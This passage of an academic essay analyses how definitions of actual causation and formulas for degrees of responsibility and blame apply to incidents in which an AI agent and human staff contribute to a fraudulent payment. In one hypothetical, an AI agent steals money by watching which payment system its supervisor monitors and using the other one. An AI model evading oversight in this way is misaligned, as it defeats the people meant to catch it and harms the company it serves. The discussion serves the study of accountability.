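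| Candidate | Original version | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw | Assume Billy does not throw. The bottle then shatters only if Suzy throws, so her throw is a cause. | Hold BH at 0, since Billy's rock did not hit. Without Suzy's throw the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. |
| Billy's throw | Assume Suzy does not throw. Part (a) holds, but resetting BH to 0 saves the bottle even if Billy throws, so part (b) fails. | Suzy's rock hits whatever Billy does, and holding variables at their actual values cannot change that. His throw is not a cause. |

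With only the variables ST, BT and BS, the two throws would be interchangeable, so no definition could distinguish them. The same problem arises if the agent and the script both submit the payment and the bank rejects the second as a duplicate. To determine whether the agent or the script caused the loss, the analyst needs a variable for whose payment the bank accepted, and therefore a log that records it.

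The versions differ on whether granting a permission that nobody uses can be a cause. Suppose an engineer had also given a second AI agent access to the account, but that agent never paid anyone. Let E = 1 if the engineer grants the access and S = 1 if the second agent tries to pay the fraudster. Ignoring the script, O = (E ∧ S) ∨ A, with E = 1, S = 0 and A = 1. Under the original version, granting the access is a cause of the loss, because the loss depends on it in the contingency S = 1, A = 0. Hopkins and Pearl found this flaw in 2003, using a case in which one man loads a gun that another never fires. The updated version of 2005 fixes it by requiring part (b) to hold even when only some of the contingency is in place. If only A is set to 0, S is still 0 and the company loses nothing, so part (b) fails. The modified version never allows S = 1.

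The three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition also treat overdetermination differently. When two reviewers approve a payment that needs only one approval, each approval is a cause under the original and updated versions. Under the modified version, neither is a cause alone, because the payment would still go through without it, but each is part of a joint cause. Halpern suggests that parts of causes often match what people ordinarily call causes. An analyst who uses the modified version should therefore treat parts of causes as causes, or neither reviewer will be held responsible. Halpern proved that any part of a cause under the modified version is a cause under the other two, so the modified version never adds a party that they leave out.

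Dividing responsibility for an outcome requires finding all its causes. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, give the first method guaranteed to do this. They chose the modified version partly because checking a candidate cause takes less computation under it. Their algorithm starts by assuming the outcome did not happen and works backwards through the equations to find every combination of values that would have prevented it. It then checks which of these combinations fit the actual context. They found the algorithm practical for models with up to 15 yes-or-no variables, but the computation can grow exponentially with the number of variables. The log of an AI agent's run can contain a hundred steps, so the analyst has to group them into fewer variables first.

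Benchmarks of AI agents' failures, by contrast, usually accept only one step as the answer. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, so if one agent invents a fact and a verifier misses it, the verifier is responsible. In the basic payment model, this rule would assign the whole loss to the reviewer, although the engineer and the AI agent are also but-for causes. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports that human annotators often disagree about such cases. Some of that disagreement may come from having to choose one cause when there are several.

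### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a different test in the 1980s. An action is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS), meaning a set of conditions that actually held and were together enough for the outcome. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, translates this into causal models. C = c is a direct NESS cause of E = e if there are other conditions W = w such that

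1. C = c and W = w both actually held;
2. together they guarantee E = e, whatever values the remaining variables take;
3. W = w does not guarantee E = e without C = c.

A NESS cause is anything linked to the outcome by a chain of direct NESS causes. In the backup case, A = 1 guarantees O = 1 by itself, so the agent's payment is a cause regardless of what the script would have done.

Chaining can produce odd results. If the agent had not paid and the script had, A = 0 would be a direct cause of B = 1, which would be a direct cause of O = 1, so the agent's not paying the fraudster would be a NESS cause of the loss. Beckers rejects the equivalent verdict about Suzy and adds a counterfactual condition. The action must lead to the outcome along some path of intermediate variables, and some alternative action must not lead to the same outcome along that path or any part of it.

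If the agent pays, the payment leads directly to the loss. Not paying would have led to the loss only through the script, which is a different path, so the payment is a cause. If the agent doesn't pay, the loss comes through the script. Paying would have led to the loss directly, and Beckers counts the direct path as part of every path, so not paying is not a cause.

This counterfactual NESS test and the Halpern-Pearl definitions disagree about the following case, which has a structure that Beckers devised. The engineer removed the agent's payment limit (L = 1). On the day of the loss the agent was offline (N = 0), so a clerk handled the invoices by hand and paid the fraudster (K = 1). Had the agent been online, it would have made the same payment unless the limit stopped it. The equations are

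K = ¬N, O = (L ∧ N) ∨ K.

The clerk's payment was sufficient for the loss. Because the agent was offline, removing the limit did not contribute to any sufficient set, so it is not a cause under either form of NESS. Under the original and updated Halpern-Pearl definitions, removing the limit is a cause, because the loss depends on the limit in the contingency where the agent is online. Under the modified definition, removing the limit and having the agent offline form a joint cause, since the company would have kept its money if the limit had been in place and the agent online. The NESS verdict is more convincing here. The limit did not apply to the clerk's payment, so the engineer should not share responsibility for the loss.

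All these definitions find a way to ignore the backup. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, justifies this by arguing that we are rarely certain of every detail in a model, so simpler models remain plausible. In the rock-throwing case, we can remove the link from Billy's hit to the bottle. The bottle then shatters if Suzy's rock hits and may or may not shatter otherwise, so the outcome depends on Suzy's throw. On this account, an actual cause is anything the outcome depends on in a suitably simplified model. This gives almost the same verdicts as Beckers's earlier definition.

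### When one party reacts to another

Holding variables at their actual values can identify the wrong causes when one party chooses its action after seeing another's. Triantafyllou and colleagues give an example in which a bodyguard can put an antidote in only one of a victim's two glasses, water or wine. The bodyguard chooses the water, an assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If the bodyguard had protected the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard could not have changed the result. Yet the modified Halpern-Pearl definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine.

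A human supervisor can be in the same position with an AI system. Suppose a company pays by bank transfer and by card, and its only supervisor can watch just one method at a time. An AI agent stealing money can see which method the supervisor is watching, and it uses the other. The supervisor watches transfers, so the agent steals through card payments.

| What one assumes | Supervisor watches | Agent uses | Money lost? |
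|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Transfers | Cards | Yes |
| Supervisor switches, agent reacts | Cards | Transfers | Yes |
| Supervisor switches, agent's choice held fixed | Cards | Cards | No |

The Halpern-Pearl verdict rests on the last row, which describes an agent that walks into the supervisor's view. This agent would not have done that. Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that one should look at the information behind an action as well as the action itself, since the agent used cards only because the supervisor was watching transfers. Their definition works in three steps:

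1. Find a set of actions that would have prevented the outcome if the parties had changed all of them, and from which no action can be dropped.
2. For each action in the set, compare what the party knew when it acted with what it would have known in the changed scenario.
3. If the information is the same, the action belongs to the cause. If it differs, the action belongs to the contingency.

The agent could have prevented the loss by using the watched system, or by not stealing. Its action alone is therefore a complete set. Adding the supervisor's choice would make the set larger than necessary, so only the agent's theft is a cause.

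Steps 2 and 3 matter in the backup case. That loss is prevented only if the agent does not pay and the script does not run, so both belong to the set. The agent would have had the same information in either scenario. But the script would have found an unpaid invoice, which it did not find in reality, so its inaction moves to the contingency. The agent's payment is again the only cause, provided the analyst treats the script as a party with its own action.

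The researchers measured how often the problem arises in a version of the card game Goofspiel with two teams of two players. In each round the players bid cards for a prize card, and the team with the higher total wins it. One team played by fixed rules, and the researchers looked for the causes of its failures to win in 50 games at each of five deck sizes. That team made 12 moves in each six-round game. In most of these games, at least two of the moves counted as parts of causes under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, but the information test would move them to the contingency. A game typically had 13 or more causes, and in most games at least four of them came with larger sets of changes than necessary.

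Correcting these errors changed the two players' degrees of responsibility, which run from 0 to 1. The largest combined change in any game was between 50% and 112%, depending on the formula. Chockler and Halpern's formula was the most sensitive of those tested to the information errors, but removing the oversized sets changed its results in only 1 of 250 games. The researchers also knew every player's rules exactly, which an analyst studying a real incident would not.

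The supervisor's excuse depends on how reliably the AI agent reacts to monitoring. If the agent notices monitoring only half the time, watching cards might have caught it. An analyst can test this by rerunning the agent with the other system monitored, as Shah does. Other human decisions need their own variables, such as employing only one supervisor or letting the agent read the monitoring settings. Either could be a but-for cause even if the choice of what to watch was not.

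### Ranking alternatives by how normal they are

An older fix keeps the Halpern-Pearl definition but excludes far-fetched contingencies. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) combined the definition with a theory of what normally happens, and Halpern later developed the idea with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. The analyst ranks possible scenarios by how normal they are, and can use only scenarios at least as normal as what actually happened to show that something is a cause.

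This works well in some cases. Suppose a security team sends the company a fake invoice only when the fraud filter is on, to show that the filter works. The filter blocks the invoice and the company keeps its money. If we hold the invoice fixed and switch off the filter, the company pays, so the filter is a cause of the company keeping its money under all three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition. But the team would not have sent the invoice with the filter off, so the ranking excludes the scenario in which it does.

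The same equations can describe cases that differ in what intuitively caused the outcome. Suppose a manager has ordered a payment and the AI agent only chooses which of two banks will carry it. This has the same structure as an example by the philosopher Ned Hall, in which an engineer flips a railway switch but both tracks lead to the same station. Most philosophers deny that flipping the switch caused the train to arrive. But if the model has a separate variable for each bank, the agent's choice qualifies as a cause of the payment, because the payment would fail if the agent had chosen differently while the second bank's variable was held at "did not carry it".

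The ranking gives the right answer here because a payment order that neither bank carries is abnormal. But the agent's payment in the backup case was a cause only because of a scenario in which the script fails to run when it should, which is equally abnormal. Unless the analyst has a reason to treat the two scenarios differently, a ranking that rules out the choice of bank as a cause also rules out the payment to the fraudster. It is safer to change the model so that a single variable records which bank carried the payment. The choice of bank is then not a cause under any version of the Halpern-Pearl definition.

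Rankings based on proper conduct have another weakness. Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, compares a trainee assassin whose supervisor will shoot if the trainee doesn't with a trainee surgeon whose supervisor will operate if the trainee doesn't. Both trainees do the job themselves, and it seems natural to say that each caused the result. Three recent definitions by the philosophers Andreas and Günther let one ignore the assassin's backup because it violates a moral norm, but not the surgeon's, because the supervisor is supposed to be there. Under these definitions, the trainee's operation is therefore not a cause of the patient's survival. By the same reasoning, an AI agent's payment would be a cause of the loss if an employee had installed the backup script without permission, but not if the company had approved it, even though the agent did the same thing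 in both cases.

Normality does not solve the bodyguard case either. Given the assassin's intentions, any scenario with the poison and the antidote in the same glass is abnormal. Excluding those scenarios clears the bodyguard but also the assassin, leaving the victim's death without a cause.

### Defining cause without a causal model

Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, keep the central idea of the modified definition and drop the equations. On their account, A is a cause of B if

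1. A and B are both true;
2. there is some true statement C such that, if A had been false and C still true, B would have been false;
3. no weaker statement than A meets the second condition.

In the backup case, C is "the script did not run". The definition works with any theory of what would have happened otherwise, including the philosopher David Lewis's, which is based on the possible worlds most similar to ours. It also covers causes that are awkward to write as variables, such as a reviewer's belief that the software had already checked the account. Halpern and Pass prove that, in causal models, their definition agrees with the modified Halpern-Pearl definition when C can only list the actual values of variables.

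The choice of C must be limited, because if C can be any "either-or" statement, everything that happened becomes a cause of the outcome. Even a modest either-or statement can be a problem in a causal model. For example, "Suzy's rock or Billy's rock did not hit" is true, and allowing it as C makes Billy's throw a cause of the broken bottle.

The two definitions can differ when an alternative action was possible only in theory. For example, Bob is in a room with a bomb that he could defuse by entering a 100-digit code, but he runs away and it explodes. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, running away is a cause of the explosion, because entering the correct code was one of his options. Under the new definition, without "either-or" statements, the answer depends on what Bob would have entered had he stayed. If he did not know the code, running away made no difference. An operator who leaves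 an AI agent running because they do not have the shutdown password is in the same position. A Halpern-Pearl analysis can give the same answer as the new definition if the analyst fixes the operator's default action in advance as the only alternative.

Lewis's approach also permits backtracking, in which changing one event changes what came before it. For example, the reviewer might have rejected the payment only after a fraud alert, which would also have stopped the script. Halpern and Pass can allow backtracking, or block it by including the earlier facts in C. Blocking it is usually better when dividing responsibility, so that the reviewer is not held responsible for what the alert would have done.

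### Choosing a definition

Halpern doubts that anyone can prove one definition of actual causation right, and aims only to show that a definition is useful. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) cites authors who would rather accept several definitions than keep looking for a single one. Intuitions about examples do not settle which definition is right either. Beckers points out that Andreas and Günther have proposed seven definitions in seven papers and have also changed their minds about the standard cases.

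The table shows the results of four tests on the cases above. "Part" means the action is part of a joint cause. The bank example uses a separate variable for each bank.

| Is this action a cause? | Intuitive answer | But-for | Modified Halpern-Pearl | Counterfactual NESS | Triantafyllou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays while a backup script waits | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
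| One of two reviewers approves when one approval is enough | Yes | No | Part | Yes | Part |
| Engineer removes the limit of an agent that is offline | No | No | Part | No | Part |
| Supervisor watches one system and the agent uses the other | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Agent chooses which bank carries a payment already ordered | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

If every action was needed for the outcome, the but-for test is enough, because all the other tests agree with it. If a backup was waiting or several actions were each sufficient, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition works well as long as the analyst counts parts of causes. It also identifies the contingency needed to compute a degree of responsibility. If a safeguard or permission belonged to an unused route, counterfactual NESS is the better choice.

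If an AI system could observe its operators' actions and adjust to them, the analyst should use the definition by Triantafyllou and colleagues, or counterfactual NESS as a check, because the Halpern-Pearl definition would hold supervisors responsible for choices that could not have helped. If a party only selected between routes to the same result, representing the route with a single variable avoids this problem. When two suitable definitions disagree about a party, the analyst should report both verdicts, because the choice between them determines whether that party receives any responsibility.

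## Computing a degree of responsibility

The tests for actual causes give only a yes-or-no result, so they cannot distinguish a reviewer whose rejection would have saved the money from one whose rejection would have made no difference because a colleague had also approved. Chockler and Halpern distinguish the two by counting how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on the reviewer's decision.

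### Counting changes

Suppose an action is an actual cause under the original Halpern-Pearl definition. Let k be the smallest number of other variables whose values one must change, within the contingencies that definition allows, before the outcome depends on the action. Its degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1).

A but-for cause needs no changes, so k = 0 and its degree is 1. An action that is not a cause has degree 0.

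Chockler and Halpern's main example is an election with 11 voters. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one of the winner's six voters could have reversed the result by switching, so each has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch, making the vote 6–5, before one voter's switch could reverse the result. So k = 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. In a 1001–0 vote, each voter has degree 1/501. People who voted for the losing candidate have degree 0.

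The degree falls as the outcome becomes more secure, so it can also measure how well a system tolerates faults. Suppose the payment limit is in place, the bank's fraud filter works and the reviewer rejects the payment, and any one of these would stop the fraud. Each safeguard then has degree 1/3 for the company keeping its money, and any two could fail without a loss. A safeguard with degree 1 would be a single point of failure.

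### Scores in the payment example

In the basic model, the engineer's change, the agent's proposal and the reviewer's approval are all but-for causes, so each scores 1. A score of 1 means that, given what everyone else did, the outcome would not have happened without that action. It does not mean that one party was solely responsible, and the scores are not shares, since they add up to 3. An investigator cannot tell from three equal scores whether the AI agent or the humans had more control.

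The scores differ when some of the actions were redundant. Suppose two reviewers both approve the payment and either approval is enough:

O = L ∧ A ∧ (R₁ ∨ R₂).

The engineer and the agent still score 1. Each reviewer scores 1/2, because one reviewer's decision affects the outcome only if the other rejects the payment. With ten such reviewers, each would score 1/10. The company could therefore lower its reviewers' scores by hiring more people who approve everything, while the agent's score would stay at 1.

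The measure applies to omissions in the same way. Suppose a fraud alert can stop a fraudulent payment only if the bank switches it on and the company assigns someone to watch it, and neither does. Correcting only one omission would not have stopped the payment, so each scores 1/2. If the bank had switched the alert on, the company's omission would have scored 1, even though the company's conduct was the same. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) applies the measure to plans such as a highway upgrade. If a plan needs n tasks and nobody performs any of them, each omission scores 1/n.

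The measure also doesn't reflect some differences in how much each party contributed. In Halpern's example, company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. The companies' scores depend on how much pollutant it takes to kill the fish.

| Amount that kills the fish | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | 1 | 1 |
| 80 kg | 1 | 0 or 1/2 |
| 50 kg | 1/2 | 1/2 |

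The companies score the same in the first and last rows, although A dumped two-thirds more. In the middle row, only A's pollution was enough by itself. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition gives B a score of 0. The original definition gives B 1/2 if A could have dumped some intermediate amount, such as 30 kg, because the outcome would then have depended on B's 60 kg.

### Whether to count variables held fixed

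In the backup script example, the agent's payment is a cause under the contingency that the script does not run. The script did not in fact run, so this contingency changes nothing about what happened, and the agent's degree of responsibility under the 2004 definition is 1.

Later versions also count variables that are merely held fixed. Halpern, in *Actual Causality* (2016), adapted the measure to the other versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition in a section called "A Naive Definition of Responsibility". For the modified definition, Alechina and colleagues give the degree as 1/k, where k is now the number of actions in the cause plus the number of variables held fixed, minimized over causes and contingencies. The agent's payment is one action and the script is one variable held fixed, so k = 2 and the agent's degree is 1/2. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification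 and Beyond*, likewise counts every variable in the contingency, which also gives 1/2.

The two counts agree on the election and on the two reviewers. They differ only when a backup was waiting. If ten scripts were waiting, each ready to pay if the agent and the other scripts did not, the agent would score 1/11 under the later count but still 1 under the 2004 count. The agent's lower score does not raise anyone else's. A reviewer whose approval both the agent and the scripts needed would score 1 under either count.

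Chockler and Halpern saw part of this problem in the rock-throwing example. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 if the analyst may assume that Billy's perfectly aimed rock misses, but 1/2 if the analyst rules that out and assumes instead that Billy does not throw. Similarly, an analyst could rule out the scenario in which a script fails to run when it should, add a variable for whether someone had switched the script on, and count switching it off as one change.

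A score of 1 fits the question of who made the payment. A score of 1/2 is closer to how much control the agent had over the loss, but it is still too high, because the agent could not have prevented the loss by refusing to pay.

### From actions to parties

An AI agent can take a hundred actions in one run, and its operators can make many decisions, so the analyst needs a score for each party as well as for each action. Triantafyllou and colleagues state the usual rule. For each cause of the outcome, let m be the number of the party's actions in the cause, and let k be the total number of actions in the cause and its contingency. The party's degree of responsibility is the highest value of m/k across all causes.

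Suppose a payment needs only one of three approvals to go through. A screening agent gives two of them, one for the invoice and one for the account, and a human reviewer gives the third. All three would have to change to stop the payment, so they form one cause with k = 3. The screening agent scores 2/3 and the reviewer 1/3.

The rule uses only the cause that gives a party its highest score, however many other causes the party took part in. Suppose the company removed the payment limit, failed to set an alert and approved the payment, and each was necessary for the loss. The company had three ways to prevent the loss and the AI agent had one, yet both score 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues credit this objection to Baier and colleagues, who regard the number of causes a party takes part in as evidence of its power over the outcome.

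Their answer is a family of measures that average over all the causes:

Σ b_c (m_c / k_c) ÷ Σ b_c,

where b_c is the weight given to cause c with a particular contingency and alternative action, m_c is the number of the party's actions in the cause, and k_c is the size of the cause and contingency together, minus any of the party's own actions in the contingency. In the last example there are four causes of one action each. With equal weights the company scores 3/4 and the agent 1/4.

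This seems a better description of who could have prevented the loss, but it depends heavily on how the analyst divides up each party's conduct. If the analyst splits the agent's one action into reading the invoice, choosing the account and submitting the proposal, and each step was necessary, there are six causes, and the company and the agent score 1/2 each, even though the incident is the same. The m/k rule avoids this problem by giving both parties 1 either way, but only because it ignores the number of causes.

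The weights matter too. Triantafyllou and colleagues try four schemes, which count:

- each distinct cause once;
- each combination of a cause and an alternative action;
- every contingency as well;
- every contingency, weighted by how much the alternative would have improved the result.

A five-round game of Goofspiel that ended 0–0 illustrates the schemes, with 19 identified combinations of cause, alternative moves and contingency. Under the m/k rule, one teammate scores 1 and the other 1/2. As the schemes counted more of these combinations, the larger share of responsibility moved from the first player to the second. One reason was that the second player had three alternative opening moves that could have helped to win the game, while the first had two.

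### An agent that would have done it again

The extra subtraction in k_c fixes a flaw that matters for persistent AI agents. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe an assassin who has two chances to poison a victim's water. The assassin uses the first and would have used the second if the water had not already been poisoned. Under the m/k rule, the cause is the first poisoning and the contingency is that the assassin does nothing at the second chance. So m = 1, k = 2 and the assassin scores 1/2, while an assassin who would have tried only once scores 1.

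An AI agent that retries after failure would benefit in the same way. Suppose it pays the fraudster on Monday but would have paid on Tuesday if it had not paid on Monday. Its score is 1/2, and if it would have kept trying for nine more days, its score is 1/10. Developers could then lower an agent's score by making it more persistent in harmful actions. The weighted family removes the party's own later actions from the count. With one possible retry, k_c = 2 − 1 = 1 and the agent scores 1, and its score stays at 1 however many times it would have retried.

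This case has the same equations as the backup script, with Tuesday's payment in place of the script's, and differs only in who owns the second payment. If the second payment would have been the agent's, the weighted family gives the agent a degree of 1. If it would have come from a script the operators run, the agent gets 1/2. An analyst therefore has to decide whether an automatic retry belongs to the agent or to the people who configured it.

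The table compares the AI agent's scores under the three rules, with equal weights in the last column. The last two rows leave the engineer and the reviewer in the context.

| Case | 2004 count | m/k rule | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic payment | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Two reviewers approve, one is enough | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| A backup script would have paid | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The agent would have paid the next day | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

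The parties' weighted scores add up to 1 in the first two rows, but they do not always do so. In the third row they add up to 1/2, because the agent's 1/2 is the only score above zero.

### How hard the scores are to compute

Finding the smallest contingency means searching through combinations of variables. Even deciding whether one action is a cause is NP-complete under the modified definition (*Searching for Actual Causes*, 2025), so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. In *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014) show that, in models with only yes-or-no variables, causes and degrees are both harder to compute under the updated definition than under the original. Alechina and colleagues prove that degrees take only polynomial time to compute when every equation uses "and" alone, as in the basic payment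 model. Once "or" appears, as with the two reviewers, causes are still easy to find but degrees become NP-complete. The backup script also needs "not", so neither result covers it. Chockler considers the full computation infeasible for all but very small systems, but manageable if one looks only for scores above a threshold. In a log of 100 yes-or-no steps, for example, checking whether a step scores at least 1/3 under the later count means changing or holding at most two other steps. That leaves about 20,000 combinations to try, compared with more than 10⁴⁷ without a threshold.

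### Measuring how large a change is needed

All these formulas count each change as one, whether it is a small adjustment or a complete reversal, so they are poorly suited to systems with continuous inputs. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) used degrees of responsibility to explain why a simulated self-driving car crashed, but in its model each obstacle on the track could only be kept or removed. A follow-up paper analysed one crash this way. Removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented it, so all five scored 1.

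The follow-up, by Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, allows obstacles to move and replaces the number of changes with their size. An obstacle's degree of responsibility is

1/(1 + d),

where d is the distance between the actual scene and the closest scene in which the outcome is different and that obstacle is part of the cause. They estimated d from 200 random rearrangements of the obstacles. The five scores became 0.36, 0.38, 0.55, 0.66 and 0.90. The score of 0.90 corresponds to a distance of about 0.11, and the score of 0.36 to about 1.78. The three highest-scoring obstacles were also the ones that reproduced the crash by themselves when the researchers removed all the others.

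In two driving simulators, ranking obstacles by these scores generally led to an explanation in fewer simulation runs than ranking them by the yes-or-no version. This is evidence that the scores help find explanations, but Yaacov and colleagues did not test whether the scores divide responsibility fairly.

The formula is difficult to apply to an AI agent and its operators because the changes it would compare have no common scale. Distances between obstacles are comparable because the obstacles are all on one track. In the payment example, the engineer might have set the limit £38,000 lower, the reviewer might have spent four more minutes on the invoice, and the agent might have had different instructions. Even for the limit alone, the score is 1/39 if the analyst measures in thousands of pounds and 1/38,001 in pounds. To compare the engineer with the reviewer, the analyst would first have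 to decide how many pounds of payment limit equal a minute of the reviewer's attention, and that decision would largely determine who scores higher.

### Does causation come in degrees?

The formulas are based on the assumption that one thing can be more of a cause of an outcome than another, and philosophers disagree about whether this is true.

Braham and van Hees argue in *Degrees of Causation* (2009) that causation can be a matter of degree. They count the sufficient sets in which an action is a necessary element (the NESS test), then divide by the sum of these counts for all the actions. Suppose a payment needs three approval points. A director has two points, two clerks have one each, and all three approve. The director is necessary to three sufficient sets: with the first clerk, with the second, and with both. Each clerk is necessary to one. The director's share is therefore 3/5 and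 each clerk's is 1/5. Chockler and Halpern's measure ranks them in the same order, giving the director 1 and each clerk 1/2. The basic payment model has only one sufficient set, so the engineer, the agent and the reviewer each get a third.

Alex Kaiserman also defends degrees of causation. In "More of a Cause" (2018), he distinguishes measures of how much an effect depended on a cause from measures of how much the cause contributed, along with others, to producing the effect. The two kinds of measure can give different results without either being wrong, because they measure different things. "Partial Liability" (2017) applies the idea of degrees of causation to tort law, arguing that defendants should be liable only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to the loss.

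Carolina Sartorio rejects degrees of causation in *More of a Cause?* (2020). She argues against the view in the ethics of war that people who contribute more to an unjust threat are liable to more harm in defence against it. If causation is all-or-nothing, there are no degrees of it on which to base liability, and people who call one cause bigger than another must be comparing something else. In the river example, when it takes 120 kg to kill the fish, company A supplied more pollutant, but the fish died only because both companies polluted, so supplying more pollutant need not make A more of a cause.

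One reply is that people constantly make such comparisons and rely on them. Huzeyfe Demirtas makes this case in *Causation Comes in Degrees* (2022), and one of his examples asks which of two factories contributed more to a river's pollution. But pollution is a total that increases with each factory's discharge, so it can be divided between them. The death of the fish and the loss of one payment are single events with thresholds, so they can't be divided this way. A better reply uses the election. Each vote in a 6–5 win differs from each vote in an 11–0 win because the causal structure is different, even if everyone's motives and duties are the same. Someone who denies degrees of causation can accept this and say that the number measures how secure the result was.

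Chockler and Halpern's measure holds whichever side is right, because it counts changes and the count is correct whatever one calls it. The dispute matters more for claims such as "the AI agent caused a third of the loss". Sartorio's position is more convincing when every action was necessary. Braham and van Hees's measure gives a third because it counts each necessary action once, and it would give a quarter if the model also included the bank's fraud filter. Any equal split among but-for causes needs a separate argument, such as one from fairness or from the incentives the split creates.

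## Allowing for what each party knew or should have known

The degree of responsibility depends only on what happened. A reviewer who approves a crude fake invoice therefore scores the same as one who approves a perfect forgery, since either could have prevented the loss by rejecting the payment. According to *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person is morally responsible for an action only if they had control over it and were sufficiently aware of what they were doing (the epistemic condition). Causal models can represent awareness by listing the situations a party thought possible before it acted, with a probability for each.

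### Degree of blame

Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility a party should have expected before acting. A party can be unsure of the facts, such as whether an invoice is genuine, and of how things work, such as whether the bank's filter catches fakes. Each situation is therefore a causal model M together with a context u, and

degree of blame = Σ Pr(M, u) × dr(M, u),

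where Pr(M, u) is the probability the party gave to the situation and dr(M, u) is the degree of responsibility its action would have in it.

Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen. One rifle has a live bullet, the other nine have blanks, and nobody knows which is which. All ten fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. A marksman who was wrongly certain of having a blank would have responsibility 1 and blame 0.

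Suppose the reviewer thought there was a 10% chance that the payment was fraudulent. If it was fraudulent, approving it would make the reviewer responsible for the loss to degree 1. If it was genuine, approving it would cause no loss, so the degree would be 0. The reviewer's degree of blame is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, although their degree of responsibility for the actual loss is 1.

Relying on someone else's checks also lowers a party's degree of blame. Suppose the AI agent puts the chance of fraud at 20% but expects the reviewer to catch nine frauds in ten. Its degree of blame for proposing the payment is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. If the reviewer trusts the agent's screening and puts the chance of fraud at 2%, the reviewer's degree of blame is also 0.02. The company has lost its money because each party relied on the other, yet neither has much blame.

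### What a party should have known

Chockler and Halpern also discuss a doctor whose patient dies after being treated with a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor didn't know about the danger, so no situation the doctor thought possible included a death from the drug, and the degree of blame is 0. A lawyer could reply that the medical literature documents the danger and that the doctor should have measured the patient's blood pressure. Given what the doctor would then have believed, the degree of blame is high.

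The formula works with either the beliefs a party held or the beliefs it should have held, so the analyst has to choose. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) describes the same choice for incidents involving AI agents. Models based on intention and culpability require actual knowledge of the facts, while models based on risk and negligence consider which consequences were reasonably foreseeable. In the payment example, suppose that comparing the account number with the supplier's earlier invoices would have raised the reviewer's estimate of the chance of fraud to 60%. The reviewer's degree of blame is 0.1 based on what they believed and 0.6 based on what they should have known.

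Judging blame only by what people actually believed rewards them for not looking. Suppose 10 of every 100 payments are fraudulent. The account check marks 15 as suspicious, of which 9 are fraudulent (60%), and misses 1 fraud among the other 85. The table shows the reviewer's total blame for all the losses.

| What the reviewer does | Losses | Total blame by actual beliefs | Total blame by what they should have known |
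|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything without checking | 10 | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Checks, then approves everything anyway | 10 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Checks and rejects the 15 suspicious payments | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A reviewer who is going to approve everything can cut their blame from 5.4 to 1.0 by not checking, though the company loses just as much. A company could likewise reduce its blame by never testing its AI agent. The should-have-known standard removes this advantage. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, judge each party by what a reasonably informed actor in its role should have anticipated, so that nobody can avoid responsibility by "manufacturing ignorance" through poor documentation or inadequate safety assessments. They also require that anyone who contributed to a foreseeable harm bear some responsibility, however complex the system.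 But they treat foreseeability as yes-or-no, so a 10% risk and a 60% risk count the same if both were foreseeable.

Some ignorance is innocent, however. Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo (2025), in *Ignorance as an excuse, formally*, borrow two cases from the philosopher Rik Peels. In the first, a father gives his daughter chocolate that a maniac has poisoned. He has no reason to suspect anything, so he is not to blame. In the second, he has heard on the news that someone is poisoning chocolate in the neighbourhood, and he notices that the bar is open. He is then partly to blame, though less than if he had known. In their logic, ignorance of a fact is a full excuse only if the fact is true in none of the alternatives the person considers. Similarly, the degree of blame is 0 when a party gives the harmful situations no probability and above 0 when it gives them some.

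Neither formula distinguishes a reviewer who never thought of fraud because nobody would have from one who never thought of it because they had stopped reading invoices. Philosophers disagree about when such ignorance is culpable. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, describes two rival views. Under volitionism, people are culpable only if they were aware that they ought to find out more. Under attributionism, they are culpable whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, argues that volitionism uses too narrow an idea of control, and bases an alternative on a person's capacities. A reviewer who skips the account check out of habit, without noticing, has an excuse under volitionism but may have none under the other two views.

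The should-have-known standard also has to fit the conditions in which the party worked. If the company gives reviewers only ten seconds per payment, they can't compare account numbers, so 0.6 is the wrong figure for the reviewer. The company's decision to set that limit then needs its own variable and its own degree of blame.

### Blameworthiness and the cost of acting differently

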